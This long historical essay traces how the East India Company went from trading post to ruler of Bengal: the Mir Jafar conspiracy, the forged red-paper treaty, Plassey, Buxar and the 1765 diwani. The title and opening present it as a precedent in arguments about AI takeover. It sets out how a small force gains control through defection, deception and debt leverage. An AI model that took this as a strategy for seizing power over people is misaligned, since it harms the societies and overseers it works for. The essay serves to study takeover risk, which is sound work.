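# Clive, Plassey and the East India Company's conquest of Bengal as a precedent for AI takeover

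## Bengal and the East India Company before 1757

On 23 June 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, Robert Clive and about 3,000 men serving the English East India Company defeated the ruler of the province, whose commander had secretly agreed to stand aside. Within eight years the Company, a London trading corporation, was collecting the taxes of one of the richest regions in the world. The case comes up in arguments about AI takeover (one or more AI systems gaining control over human society against people's will). It appears there alongside the Spanish and Portuguese conquests that *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offered as evidence that a small force can occasionally seize a much larger society.

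### The Company

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I gave a royal charter to 218 men who wanted to trade with the East Indies. Ships, crews, guns and spices were expensive and brought no return for years, so the founders set the Company up as a joint stock, so that anyone could buy a share and take part of the profit without helping to run the business. At first it raised small sums for each voyage, but by 1617 a single subscription brought in £1.6 million, according to *The Anarchy* (Dalrymple, 2019). The shareholders elected directors, who ran the Company with a tiny staff, and a century after its founding the head office had thirty-five permanent employees.

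The charter gave the Company a monopoly of English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan. According to an essay quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, it precisely limited the Company to setting up trading posts, negotiating with rulers and defending its commerce. Dalrymple finds the wording loose enough for later officials to claim it gave them the right to raise armies, mint money, make laws and wage war. The Company's conduct fits his reading better. Its first fleet seized a Portuguese ship, and by the 1670s its settlement at Madras was minting gold coins.

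The Company's employees in India lived and traded in "factories", trading stations with warehouses, some of them protected by walls and cannon. Three settlements, Madras, Bombay and Calcutta, grew into the seats of separate administrations called presidencies. Employees also traded on their own account, often in partnership with Indian merchants and moneylenders, and many earned more this way than from their salaries. The personal fortune of an employee in Bengal could therefore depend on local politics and have little to do with the shareholders' dividend.

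London could not supervise him closely either, because the directors were many months' sail away, and a question and its answer could together take more than a year. News travelled slowly even within India. Calcutta fell on 20 June 1756, and the news reached Madras, 1,000 miles down the coast, in August, according to Roberts in *A victory of significance*. Welsch (2010), in *Forging the Conqueror's Sword*, an honours thesis at Emory University, notes that historians have long seen this distance as the reason employees could interpret their orders so freely. She adds that the three presidencies were also independent of one another, a fact that became important in 1756.

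### The war of 1686–90

For most of the seventeenth century the Company kept to trade because it had no real alternative. The Mughal emperors ruled most of India and, by Dalrymple's figure, had some 4 million men under arms. In 1632 their troops took a fortified Portuguese settlement in Bengal within days. Sir Thomas Roe, whom James I sent to the Mughal court in 1615, came home and advised the directors to avoid forts and land wars and to seek profit "at sea and in a quiett trade".

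Sir Josiah Child took over the direction of the Company in 1681. His agents in Bengal complained that Mughal officials were extorting money from them, and in 1686 he sent 19 warships, 200 cannon and 600 soldiers to stop it. But the emperor Aurangzeb had just conquered the two great sultanates of the Deccan, the plateau of southern India, so his army was free to fight the English. It easily defeated the landing parties, plundered the Company's trading posts at Hughli, Patna and Kasimbazar, and drove the Company out of Bengal.

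On the west coast, a Mughal force besieged Bombay. Easy History, a popular history site, puts the force at between 14,000 and 20,000 men and, citing research by the historians Margaret Hunt and Philip Stern, reports that over 90 per cent of the city's population and 95 per cent of its garrison died. Hunt and Stern (2021) describe Company Bombay as a city that could not insulate itself militarily from the powers around it. The Company sued for peace. Under the 1690 terms, it paid a fine of 150,000 rupees, agreed to disband its armed units for a year and accepted a 4 per cent tax on its goods. Aurangzeb then let the traders back in, and that August the Company agent Job Charnock began a new settlement, Calcutta, on swampy ground in Bengal to replace the lost factories.

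In the war of 1686–90, the East India Company attacked in Bengal and lost badly. At Plassey it won there with fewer than twenty English deaths, by the count in History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company*. This is only roughly a controlled comparison, because in the seventy years between the two campaigns the Mughal empire broke up and European infantry became far more dangerous than Child's soldiers, who still carried pikes. Either change might explain a good part of the different result.

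### The empire after 1707

Aurangzeb spent his last decades fighting the Marathas, a Hindu power of the western Deccan. Their light cavalry avoided pitched battles, cut off his columns' supplies and retook forts as soon as he had moved on. The war grew more expensive while rebellions elsewhere reduced the taxes that paid for it. After he died in 1707, his successors fought over the throne, and four emperors held it in 1719.

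Provincial governors began to act independently of Delhi. In 1724 one of Aurangzeb's old generals, Nizam ul-Mulk, left Delhi without permission and took control of Hyderabad in the south. The governor of Avadh, in the north, built his own power base in much the same way. Such governors, or nawabs, kept using the emperor's name and seal of approval, but by the 1750s they were effectively independent rulers. The Company noticed the change early. In 1710, after a local Mughal commander had seized two Englishmen, its men near Madras laid waste to fifty-two towns and villages, and the directors approved.

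The worst blow to Delhi was the invasion of 1739 by Nadir Shah, a soldier who had seized the throne of Persia. He brought about 150,000 men against a Mughal host that Dalrymple puts at around a million, perhaps half of them fighters (a figure that seems high). Nadir's horsemen drew the Mughal heavy cavalry into a charge, then parted to expose a line of swivel guns, which fired at point-blank range. Nadir captured the emperor by inviting him to dinner and refusing to let him leave. His troops sacked Delhi, where a Dutch newswriter reported at least 100,000 dead. After fifty-seven days he went home with treasure worth an estimated £87.5 million at the time.

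After the Persians took Delhi, the governors of Hyderabad and Avadh stopped sending their taxes there, and the emperor could no longer pay his soldiers. But he kept his throne and the legal authority to grant titles and rights. These included the diwani, the right to collect a province's revenue, which a later emperor granted to the Company in 1765. William Bolts, who had worked for the Company, thought that seeing a few Persians take Delhi so easily had made Europeans hope for conquests of their own.

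Historians disagree about how bad conditions were beyond Delhi. The established view is that the eighteenth century was not a dark age, because regional economies and courts grew as Mughal rule from Delhi failed. Dalrymple accepts much of this view but thinks it goes too far, because nearly every traveller of the period describes bloodshed and roads that were unsafe without an armed escort. The travellers' accounts he cites are strongest for the country around Delhi and Agra, while his own evidence on Bengal in the 1750s supports the established view.

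### Bengal under the nawabs

Bengal, with the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa, had roughly 20 million people in 1765, according to the essay on (Roughly) Daily. Its million weavers made silks and muslins that sold all over the world. In the early eighteenth century the Dutch and English companies together shipped in about 4.15 million rupees' worth of cargo a year to pay for what they bought, 85 per cent of it silver. The province's revenues rose by 40 per cent between the 1720s and the 1750s. Dalrymple reports in *The Two Mughal Princes Who Stood in the Way* that, by some estimates, Bengal's capital, Murshidabad, was about as populous as London.

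A nawab of Bengal governed with the help of people who could also remove him. The most important were the Jagat Seths, a banking family whose title means "bankers of the world". They owed their position partly to disorder outside Bengal. Murshid Quli Khan, who governed Bengal in the 1720s, still sent Delhi half a million pounds sterling a year, but the roads had become too dangerous for wagons of bullion, so he moved the money through the family's credit network. The Jagat Seths came to control the minting of coins and the collection and transfer of revenue. They also lent widely, and the Company borrowed an average of 400,000 rupees a year from them between 1718 and 1730.

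A nawab also had to keep his army commanders content. In 1740 a general named Aliverdi Khan seized Bengal in a coup that the Jagat Seths planned and financed. He proved to be an able choice. The Marathas invaded Bengal repeatedly through the 1740s, and Aliverdi beat them back by fighting well and, in 1744, by inviting their leaders to a peace conference and having them murdered in the tent. During these invasions he stopped sending revenue to Delhi, and he never resumed. Bengal kept the money but lost whatever protection the emperor could still offer. Any nawab now depended on his own officers and on the bankers who paid them, and both groups had seen in 1740 how to replace one.

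### The wars with the French in the south

While Aliverdi was fighting the Marathas, the English and French companies were at war around Madras and the French post of Pondicherry. The French governor, Joseph-François Dupleix, had asked the English in Madras for a pact of neutrality because war would hurt his private trade. A Royal Navy squadron then arrived and captured French ships, including one in which he had a large stake. In September 1746 he retaliated by taking Madras, which had a garrison of 300.

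The nawab of the Carnatic, the Mughal province around Madras, had forbidden the attack and sent his son with an army to punish it. On 24 October, at the Adyar River, 10,000 Mughal troopers met about 700 French-trained sepoys, Indian soldiers drilled, armed and paid in the European manner. The sepoys fired in disciplined volleys, with field guns throwing grapeshot at close range, and the nawab's army ran. It lost over 300 men and the French lost two. (A historian at the nawab's court blamed a surprise attack at night, so the casualty figures may make the tactics look somewhat more effective than they were.) By this time flintlock muskets and socket bayonets had replaced pikes, so infantry could fire continuously and then charge. Screws for raising and lowering the barrels had made light cannon more accurate. With these weapons, a small trained force could stand against cavalry that outnumbered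 it many times over. The English company copied the French and began training its own sepoys.

Dupleix also discovered a political use for his regiments. When Britain and France made peace, he kept them and hired them out to Indian rulers and claimants. The sons of Nizam ul-Mulk were fighting over Hyderabad, and rival claimants were fighting over the Carnatic. Dupleix backed one side in each dispute. His clients paid in land and in rights to collect revenue, so Indian taxes now covered the cost of the sepoys who had put those clients in power. He received £77,500, the port of Masulipatnam and an estate worth £20,000 from the Hyderabad succession alone. The English tried the same thing in the small kingdom of Tanjore in 1749 and failed badly, but they later got better at it.

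Clive was one of those who got better. He had come to Madras in 1744 as a "writer", or junior clerk, and became a soldier during the war. The Victorian Web, in a review of *The Anarchy*, quotes Dalrymple's judgement that his success at Arcot in 1751 was "a crucial moment in the rising confidence of the Company in India". That confidence was somewhat excessive. The governor of Madras was writing that any European nation with a tolerable force could overrun the country, yet the southern wars dragged on for a decade and settled very little. But they gave Madras an experienced army and officers who had seen a few hundred men decide who would rule.

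### Calcutta lost and retaken

None of this had happened in Bengal, where Aliverdi kept the peace and the Company's men traded. But shortly before his death, visitors from the south told him how the Europeans there had gone from being useful auxiliaries to installing and deposing nawabs. So when he learned that the English were repairing the walls of Calcutta without permission, he ordered the English and French companies to pull down their fortifications. The French replied tactfully and bribed his officials. Roger Drake, the governor of Calcutta, had instructions from his directors to rebuild in case the French attacked, and he sent back a refusal that the court considered insolent.

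Aliverdi died on 9 April 1756 and his grandson Siraj ud-Daula, in his early twenties, succeeded him. Dalrymple writes that no source in any language contains praise for the new nawab. Welsch points out that British imperial historians emphasized his vices to present Clive's conquest as a liberation. But Jean Law, the French official who was Siraj's political ally, described him as harshly as anyone did, and Law had no reason to oblige the British. Siraj's choice of enemies mattered more for what followed than his morals. He insulted his grandfather's commanders to their faces. He demanded 30 million rupees from Mahtab Rai, the head of the Jagat Seth house, and struck him when he said it was impossible.

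Then Drake expelled the nawab's envoy from Calcutta without an audience. Siraj heard while marching against a rival cousin and turned his army round. The Company's factory at Kasimbazar, whose 200 men guessed that they faced 30,000, surrendered to him in early June. Calcutta was hardly better prepared. Drake could gather only about 500 defenders and muskets for half of them, Welsch reports, and after two days of shelling most of the men in the fort deserted, including officers. Those left behind broke into the officers' quarters and drank the alcohol they found. The city fell on 20 June. Siraj told the Dutch that he could exterminate ten such nations as the English, a reasonable belief given how quickly Calcutta had fallen.

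His men shut their prisoners in a small dungeon that became notorious as the Black Hole of Calcutta. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey* gives the familiar figures of 123 dead out of 146 and traces them to one survivor's account. Historians have disputed them ever since. The British later used the story to justify conquest.

Madras had the army that Calcutta lacked. Welsch attributes this to the separate histories of the two presidencies, which is a more convincing explanation than the older one based on Clive's genius and Drake's foolishness. Years of small wars, funded partly by profits from the Bengal trade, had turned the Madras establishment into a military force. The loss of Calcutta gave the Madras council a reason to withdraw troops from an indecisive conflict in the south and use them elsewhere. Clive sailed with 900 British troops and 1,500 sepoys.

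The British state helped the Company, a private corporation, go to war with the nawab. Vice Admiral Charles Watson of the Royal Navy carried Clive's expedition round the Bay of Bengal in his ships, and it included regular soldiers of the Crown's 39th Regiment. Clive held a royal commission as lieutenant colonel, valid only in India. The expedition drove out a garrison of 3,000 and had retaken Calcutta by February 1757. That month Siraj made peace, restoring the Company's trading privileges and agreeing to compensate it for its losses. He kept his throne and his army, and Clive's troops stayed in Bengal.

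## The plot against Siraj ud-Daula and the battle of Plassey

In March 1757, with Britain and France again at war, Clive took Chandernagore, the French post upriver from Calcutta. Siraj blamed its fall on a letter of permission he had sent to Admiral Watson, and he never forgave William Watts, who had talked him into writing it. Watts was head of the Company's factory at Kasimbazar and its representative at the nawab's court in nearby Murshidabad, and he handled much of the plot. His *Memoirs of the Revolution in Bengal, Anno Dom. 1757*, published in 1760, is not a neutral account, as he writes about himself in the third person and with great admiration, but it includes the drafts of the treaty as well as the final text.

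### The approaches to Watts

Siraj hired the French soldiers who had escaped from Chandernagore, at 10,000 rupees a month. He also offered Bussy, the French commander in the Deccan, 2 million rupees to march into Bengal. He told his ministers that he would behead or impale Watts if English troops moved, and they passed the threat on to Watts, as Siraj intended.

Siraj's own officers were frightened of him too. Late in April one of his divisional commanders, Yar Lutf Khan, sent word that he had something important to tell Watts. Spies were watching Watts's house, so Watts sent Omichund, a rich Calcutta merchant who had lost money and goods when Siraj took the city. Yar Lutf Khan told Omichund that the nawab would attack the English at the first good opportunity, and offered to fight on their side and pay them in land and cash if they made him nawab. Clive heard that the Jagat Seths were backing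 Yar Lutf Khan.

Soon afterwards a better candidate came forward. Mir Jafar was the paymaster and commander of the nawab's army and had married Aliverdi's sister. His messenger told Watts that Mir Jafar expected to be murdered whenever he went to court, and went only with his troops drawn up under arms and led by his son. Several other officers would join him, among them Rai Durlabh, one of Siraj's chief ministers. Watts recommended Mir Jafar to Clive as the abler and better connected man, but doubted that the conspirators had the courage to attempt anything without English troops.

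On 1 May the select committee, the Company's senior men in Bengal, resolved to join the plot. They recorded in their minutes that a revolution would be "extremely for the advantage of the Company's affairs". Dalrymple points out that their orders from London were to repulse the French and avoid wars with Indian rulers. On 2 May Clive sent Watts a draft treaty. He also broke up his camp and wrote Siraj a soothing letter.

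### What Mir Jafar promised

To secure Mir Jafar's defection at Plassey, the Company promised him the throne and the support of its army. He promised the Company a fortune in return, and nearly all the money went from him to the Company.

The sums demanded of Mir Jafar grew as the treaty was drafted. Clive's first draft asked for compensation for the Company and for Europeans who had lost property at Calcutta, and expressly left out Indians and Armenians. Watts added them. The committee worried that Mir Jafar might find 10 million rupees for the Company extravagant, so it left that figure blank for Watts, who filled in the full amount. Outside the treaty, Mir Jafar also promised gifts to the army, the naval squadron and the committee members. Malleson's 1893 biography, *Lord Clive*, lists 280,000 rupees for Clive and 240,000 for Watts, so the men who negotiated for the Company had a large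 personal stake in the result.

| Recipient | Rupees | Pounds, at Watts's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Company | 10,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| English inhabitants of Calcutta | 5,000,000 | 625,000 |
| Hindu, Muslim and other inhabitants | 2,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Armenian inhabitants | 700,000 | 87,500 |
| Army and naval squadron (private promise) | 5,000,000 | 625,000 |
| Committee members (private promise) | 1,280,000 | 160,000 |
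| Total | 23,980,000 | 2,997,500 |

Dalrymple gives higher figures. In his account, Mir Jafar and the Jagat Seths offered 28 million rupees, or £3 million, which he equates with Bengal's entire annual revenue, and 110,000 rupees a month for the Company's troops. Mir Jafar then conceded another £1 million to the Company for the loss of Calcutta and £500,000 to its European inhabitants. At ten rupees to the pound, the last two sums look very similar to the table's first two lines, so Dalrymple may be counting them twice, but even the table's lower total is most of a year's revenue.

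Mir Jafar also promised the Company all the French factories in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa and the right to collect the rents of the land south of Calcutta as far as Kulpi. He agreed to build no new forts on the river below Hughli and to pay for English troops whenever he called on them. In return he got the government of the three provinces, an ally with an army, and the removal of a master who he thought meant to kill him.

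Mir Jafar was promising money he did not yet have. Rai Durlabh objected that Siraj's treasury could not cover the payments, and proposed that the two sides split whatever they found there. Watts writes that Rai Durlabh dropped the idea when he realised that he could take a commission on payments under a treaty but not on a split.

The Company did bribe some courtiers. In *The Road to Plassey*, an extract from a 1998 paper published in The Daily Star, the historian Sushil Chaudhury reports that the English and the French were both bribing as many courtiers as they could afford. The English could afford more, and the French were left with men the English did not particularly want. These bribes helped the Company gain access to the court, but they were not used to buy Mir Jafar's support.

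### The false treaty

Omichund wanted his share. Watts's draft of 14 May has a clause giving him 3 million rupees, as much as it gives to all the Hindu inhabitants of Calcutta together. Two days later he went to Siraj and told him, as a deadly secret, that the English had made peace with Bussy. It was an invention, and the grateful nawab ordered the repayment of 400,000 rupees that a local raja owed him. Then he threatened to reveal the plot unless the treaty guaranteed his money. (Malleson puts this demand at 2 million.)

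Clive had two treaties drawn up, a real one on white paper that left Omichund out and a false one on red paper that included a clause for him. The English showed Omichund the false one. Admiral Watson would not sign it, so somebody else wrote his name on it. Clive later told a committee of the House of Commons that, as far as he could remember, Watson had not objected to this. Watts printed both the draft with the clause and the final treaty without it, but never mentioned the trick in his narrative of the negotiations.

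According to Watts, the false treaty kept Omichund quiet only until he was safely out of Murshidabad, when he gave the secret away. By June people were talking openly about the conspiracy. Even so, on the evening of 4 June (Watts says the 5th), Watts was carried to Mir Jafar's house in a covered litter of the kind women used, which no guard would open. Mir Jafar swore to the real treaty on the Quran and on his son's head.

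### The march and the council of war

On 12 June Watts and his colleagues fled on horseback, pretending to go hunting. Clive marched from Chandernagore the next day, after sending Siraj an ultimatum that accused him of breaking the February peace.

Siraj had by now dismissed Mir Jafar from his post, and his loyal officers urged him to go further and attack Mir Jafar. Other advisers, some of them in the plot, told Siraj that he needed every man he had to fight the English. Siraj took their advice and reconciled with Mir Jafar, and the two swore friendship on the Quran. Jean Law, Siraj's French ally, thought that anyone but Siraj would have found a way to imprison Mir Jafar, Rai Durlabh and the Jagat Seths, and that the English would then probably not have dared to advance.

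Mir Jafar had therefore sworn to support both sides within about two weeks, and Clive had never met him. Clive's men took the fort at Katwa on the way, and there he received a letter in which Mir Jafar wrote that the reconciliation was a pretence. Mir Jafar admitted that he had also sworn not to help the English, but said the agreement must be carried out. The next day Clive received a report that Mir Jafar had called Watts a spy in front of the nawab's men and threatened to destroy the English if they crossed the river. Clive wrote to the committee that he would not cross without Mir Jafar's support. With enough grain, he could stay at Katwa through the rains and look for other allies, perhaps the Marathas.

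On 21 June Clive asked his officers whether they should attack at once without help or wait at Katwa for some Indian power to join them. Although the commander customarily spoke last, Clive spoke first, against attacking, and twelve officers agreed with him. Seven, led by Major Eyre Coote, wanted to fight. Within about an hour Clive had changed his mind. According to Malleson, he was sitting under some trees going over the arguments when a more encouraging letter arrived from Mir Jafar. The army crossed the river on the 22nd, marched for eight hours through often waist-deep floodwater, and reached a mango grove at Plassey at one in the morning.

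### Who made the plot?

In *The Battle of Plassey*, his report of 26 July to the directors, Clive wrote that the nawab's officers had "made overtures to us". Watts also says that the officers made the first approach. Both men had a reason to say this, since the directors had told their employees to keep out of such wars.

Dalrymple accepts the order of events and stresses the bankers' role. He writes that a group of Indian financiers brought in a foreign corporation's private army to remove a ruler who threatened their income, and that this was new in Indian history. He points out that the offers rose while the committee haggled over its terms, and that the committee disobeyed London, which makes an imperial master plan unlikely. The Royal Historical Society's *A Historian and his Times* quotes an older, similar argument by the historian C. A. Bayly, who wrote that an eighteenth-century crisis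 drew Indian capital "inexorably into partnership with the alien invader".

Chaudhury rejects both the crisis and the idea that Indians led the conspiracy. *The Prelude to Empire* (Chaudhury 2000) argues that the British engineered it. His evidence in the 1998 paper comes largely from the Company's records. Watts warned that the conspirators would stay neutral until they saw who won. On 11 June the committee discussed its "project for a revolution" and decided to march quickly, before Siraj could discover the secret and kill Mir Jafar. From Katwa, Clive looked for other allies in case Mir Jafar failed him, so he evidently meant to depose Siraj with or without the men who had supposedly invited him.

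This is strong evidence about June, but much weaker evidence about April, when the plot with the Company began, and weaker still about the period before that. The Daily Star (2022) points out that Mir Jafar was plotting before Clive reached Bengal. He and Siraj's aunt, Ghaseti Begum, had encouraged Siraj's cousin Shaukat Jang to march on Murshidabad. Shaukat Jang tried twice and died the second time. Pillai's *The war that defined modern India*, a review of Chakravarti's recent book on Plassey, likewise describes courtiers with several motives of their own, from money to personal injury.

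Chaudhury is probably wrong about who first wanted Siraj gone, but he is right that the Company's men were much more than hired soldiers. Watts chose between the two candidates, and he and Clive kept the scheme moving when the conspirators hesitated. The earlier attempt to replace Siraj with Shaukat Jang had failed without the Company's help.

### The battle

Siraj's army lay behind an entrenchment about a mile from the grove. Estimates of its size vary. Clive's report gives 15,000 horse and 35,000 foot. Watts, who was there, gives the same number of horse but 20,000 to 30,000 foot, and Malleson gives a total of 68,000 men. The cavalry was good, but the infantry had little discipline and carried matchlocks, pikes and bows. Siraj also had between forty and fifty-three cannon, most of them heavy pieces on wheeled platforms, each pulled by forty or fifty yoke of oxen, and about fifty Frenchmen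 with four light guns of their own. Clive had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them sepoys, and, by most accounts, eight six-pounders and two howitzers.

At daybreak on 23 June the nawab's army came out and formed a long arc around the grove. The French took up a position at a pond with high banks, facing Clive. Mir Madan, the most loyal of Siraj's generals, was behind them with 5,000 cavalry and 7,000 infantry. Mir Jafar, Yar Lutf Khan and Rai Durlabh, who were all in the plot, commanded the rest of the arc. If they had closed in, they would have pinned the English against the river.

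The nawab's guns opened fire, and in the first half-hour Clive lost thirty men killed or wounded. His light guns had little effect on the nawab's heavy batteries, so he pulled his line back into the grove, where a mud bank sheltered the men. At about eleven he and his officers decided to hold on until midnight and then attack the nawab's camp.

Then it rained hard for an hour. The National Army Museum notes that the English gunners covered their powder with tarpaulins and the nawab's gunners did not. The nawab's guns almost stopped firing. His cavalry charged, assuming the English guns were useless too, and ran into heavy fire. A cannonball killed Mir Madan.

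In Malleson's account, Siraj called Mir Jafar to his tent, threw his turban at Mir Jafar's feet and begged him to defend it. Mir Jafar promised, went back to his troops and wrote to Clive, urging him to attack. Rai Durlabh then came in and told Siraj that the battle was lost and that he should flee. At about two in the afternoon, Siraj ordered his army back behind the entrenchment and rode off on a fast camel with 2,000 horsemen.

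Clive knew none of this, because Mir Jafar's letter did not reach him until the evening. He was resting in a hunting lodge when Major James Kilpatrick saw the enemy withdrawing and, without orders, led two companies against the French at the pond. Clive hurried out, reprimanded him and took over the attack. The French fell back to a redoubt at the corner of the entrenchment. Clive hesitated to storm it because a large body of troops was hovering on his right. His gunners had fired on them several times to keep them away. When they withdrew, he guessed that they were Mir Jafar's and sent his men in. The battle was over by five o'clock.

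Clive counted 22 dead and 50 wounded on his side, most of them sepoys. He put the enemy's dead at about 500, while Malleson estimates a thousand killed and wounded.

### The odds

On Clive's figures the nawab had 50,000 men against 3,000, or nearly 17 to 1. A total of 45,000 gives 15 to 1, and Watts's lowest count gives about 12 to 1. But the three divisions in the plot stood still. If only Mir Madan's 12,000 men and the French are counted, the odds fall to 4 to 1. The 12,000 is Malleson's figure, and if he overstated Mir Madan's force by as much as he seems to have overstated the whole army, the odds were closer to 3 to 1. The odds in artillery are harder to estimate, because Clive describes cannon all around him, and some of those near the idle divisions probably fired. He may have faced four or five times as many guns as he had, and much heavier ones.

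Winning from behind a mud bank while outnumbered 4 to 1 was not very surprising in 1757. At the Adyar River eleven years earlier, French-trained sepoys had won against much longer odds without any traitors to help them. Plassey is surprising mostly because about 38,000 of Siraj ud-Daula's men watched without fighting.

A fight in February gives a better idea of what the Company could do in Bengal by itself. Siraj had returned to Calcutta with about 40,000 men, and before dawn on the 4th Clive marched into his camp in thick fog. When the fog lifted, Clive was in the middle of the camp and had to fight his way out. He lost 57 men killed, more than twice as many as at Plassey, against an army that had made no bargain with him. The attack frightened Siraj into the February peace but did not unseat him. The Company's military advantage was large enough to win concessions from a nawab, but nothing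 before Plassey had shown that it was large enough to replace one.

Clive seems to have thought so too. He asked his council of war whether to fight without help, and thirteen of the twenty officers voted against it. The other seven included Coote, a capable soldier, so an unaided attack was perhaps not hopeless. But Watts, who saw the battle, thought competent enemy commanders could have surrounded the grove and left Clive to force his way out in the dark.

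Drill and gunnery still mattered a great deal. Ghulam Husain Khan, a Bengali historian writing in 1781, thought Europeans had no equals in firing "with both order and rapidity", and the repulse of the cavalry supports his view. Watts had predicted that the conspirators would help only by staying neutral. They did little else during the battle, so the Company's troops had to defeat Mir Madan themselves.

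The rain was lucky for Clive, but he was planning to attack that night anyway, so it may only have hastened his victory. Mir Madan's death probably mattered more, since it left Siraj taking advice from men who had already conspired against him. Mohanlal, the other man Siraj relied on, had been ill, perhaps from poison, and Chaudhury thinks this illness affected the outcome more than anything else.

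Betrayal was the largest cause of Siraj ud-Daula's defeat. It kept about three-quarters of his army out of the fight, then led him to leave the field while the battle was still undecided. It also gave Clive a successor whom the army and the court might obey. Mir Jafar came to the English camp the next morning, unsure how Clive would receive him after he had done nothing during the battle. When the guard presented arms, he recoiled, thinking they were about to kill him. Clive embraced him and saluted him as nawab of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

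## From a client ruler to Company government, 1757 to 1773

Plassey gave Bengal a new nawab but at first changed little else about its government. Mir Jafar appointed the ministers, commanded the army and collected the taxes, as earlier nawabs had. Clive assured him, in a letter quoted on The Victorian Web, that the Company would "attend solely to commerce". The Company gained control of the revenue eight years after Plassey and began to govern openly after fifteen. Its takeover began with the debts Mir Jafar had run up to win the throne.

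### Mir Jafar's debts

Siraj fled upriver, and Mir Jafar's son Miran had him killed. On 7 July 1757 the first payment, 7.5 million rupees, left for Calcutta in 200 boats. According to an extract from *The Anarchy* on Scroll.in, Mir Jafar gave the Company and its employees £1,238,575 in all, including at least £170,000 for Clive, nearly five times his promised share. Mir Jafar later also gave Clive the rent that the Company owed for its new lands south of Calcutta, about £27,000 a year, so the Company now owed rent to its own employee.

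Rai Durlabh had been right that the treasury could not cover the payments promised in the treaty. Mir Jafar paid what he could and assigned the Company the taxes of several districts for the rest. He then could not pay his own soldiers, who mutinied, and rebellions broke out in Midnapur, Purnea and Patna. He needed the Company's sepoys to put down the rebellions, and the treaty required him to pay for them, so each time they helped him he fell further into debt.

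Late in 1758 Clive wrote to the chairman of the Company's directors that 2,000 European soldiers could subdue all of Bengal, because the nawab's troops would serve whoever paid them best. In January 1759 he suggested to William Pitt, the minister running Britain's war, that the Crown take the province, since it might be too large for a trading company. Pitt did not act on the idea. Clive was boasting about the 2,000 men, but he was right about pay. The Company had raised its first battalion of Bengal sepoys in 1757 from men who had served in the nawab's army, according to Akarinohon's *Bengal Army*, and it had twenty more battalions by 1764.

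### Mir Qasim

Clive sailed for home in February 1760. The new governor, Henry Vansittart, found his treasury short of money and Mir Jafar behind with his payments. Mir Jafar's son-in-law, Mir Qasim, offered better terms. That October Vansittart took troops to Murshidabad and surrounded the palace. Mir Jafar gave up the throne and retired to Calcutta. Mir Qasim gave the Company three districts, Burdwan, Midnapur and Chittagong, whose taxes would pay for its troops. He also promised the leading councillors about £200,000.

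The Company had needed a conspiracy at court and a battle to replace a nawab in 1757, but only an evening's show of force in 1760. It also took land this time. A nawab could fall behind on a debt, but the Company could collect the taxes of three districts itself every year and use them to pay for an army in Bengal.

Mir Qasim ruled in his own right, which the Company's officials in Calcutta had not wanted. In *William Dalrymple*, a Travels Through Time podcast interview, Dalrymple rates him almost as effective as Clive. Mir Qasim moved his capital far from Calcutta, reformed the revenue system, hired Armenians to train his infantry and copied the Company's weapons. Dalrymple thinks he was the first Indian ruler to realise that the Company's victories came from training and equipment that anyone could acquire.

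Mir Qasim and the Company fell out over customs duties. A Mughal emperor had exempted the Company's own imports and exports in 1717. Its employees used the exemption for their private trade inside Bengal, in goods such as salt and tobacco, and sold passes that let Indian merchants avoid the duty too. Merchants who paid it could not compete, and the nawab lost revenue. Late in 1762 Vansittart agreed with Mir Qasim that Englishmen would pay 9 per cent on their private trade. Most of Vansittart's council traded privately, and they rejected the agreement.

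Mir Qasim then abolished the duties for everyone. He gave up much revenue, but his own merchants could now compete on equal terms. The council demanded that he tax those merchants again. In June 1763 William Ellis, the Company's chief at Patna, seized the city. Mir Qasim's troops took it back. The council went to war and restored Mir Jafar, who renewed the English exemption.

The Company beat Mir Qasim's new infantry in several hard battles. As he retreated, his men killed about 150 English prisoners at Patna. He also put to death the two heads of the Jagat Seth house, six years after they had backed the Company against Siraj.

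### Buxar

Mir Qasim escaped to Avadh, where the nawab, Shuja ud-Daula, took him in. Shah Alam, the Mughal emperor, who had not yet been able to rule from Delhi, joined them. Shuja told the English to "revert to your original profession of trade" or face war. On 3 May 1764 the allies attacked Patna, where the Company's commander, John Carnac, had spent three weeks building earthworks. Carnac's guns broke up Shuja's charges. Mir Qasim, who had already lost to the Company's artillery, refused to send his men forward. Shuja withdrew up the Ganges to Buxar, where he imprisoned Mir Qasim and took his treasure.

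The Company's sepoys had mutinied over pay. Major Hector Munro took command and executed more than twenty of them by tying them to the mouths of cannon and firing. On 23 October he met Shuja's army at Buxar. FIBIS's *Battle of Buxar* gives Munro 7,072 men (857 Europeans, 5,297 sepoys and 918 Indian cavalry) and 20 guns. Other counts in World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Buxar* range from roughly 5,000 to 9,000 men. The National Army Museum puts Shuja's army at nearly 40,000 men, and FIBIS puts it at 50,000, with 133 guns. Dalrymple has 150,000 marching on Patna that spring, a figure so much higher that it probably includes camp followers. On the lower counts of Shuja's army, Munro was outnumbered 6 or 7 to 1.

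Munro nearly lost. Shuja's Afghan cavalry rode round the Company's line and attacked from behind, and the reserves fled. But the cavalry stopped to plunder the camp. Shuja thought he had won and sounded the victory trumpets, and several of his commanders left their posts to congratulate him. Jean-Baptiste Gentil, a French officer with Shuja, wrote that Munro had ordered up his supply barges for a retreat, but they were slow to come. With no way out, Munro charged the wing next to the Ganges, which the commanders' absence had weakened, and broke it.

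Buxar is much better evidence of the Company's fighting strength than Plassey. Mir Qasim was a prisoner and the emperor only watched, but Shuja's own army was large and it fought. The battle is also evidence that the two sides were closely matched. The Company's men had the same sorts of weapons as some of the units facing them. Munro called discipline "the only superiority that Europeans possess in this country", and it saved him because his opponents had none when they needed it.

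### The grant of the diwani

Mir Jafar died in February 1765. The council installed his teenage son, Najm ud-Daula, on condition that he disband most of his army and accept a chief minister the Company had chosen, Muhammad Reza Khan. The nawab lost control of his taxes six months later.

Clive was returning as governor because the directors had lost confidence in the men he had left behind. When he reached Madras and heard about Buxar, he wrote to his banker in cipher to mortgage his property and buy Company shares, according to Travels Through Time.

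On 12 August 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company would pay the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year out of the revenue, give the nawab about 5.4 million for his household, the courts and the police, and keep the rest. Clive told the directors to expect a yearly surplus of about £1.65 million after the cost of the army, though military spending soon used up much of it. A later painting shows the emperor on a throne, handing over a scroll in public. According to Sethi's *A saga of corporate greed and plunder*, the real transfer took place in Clive's tent, and the throne was Clive's armchair, set on his dining table under a chintz bedspread.

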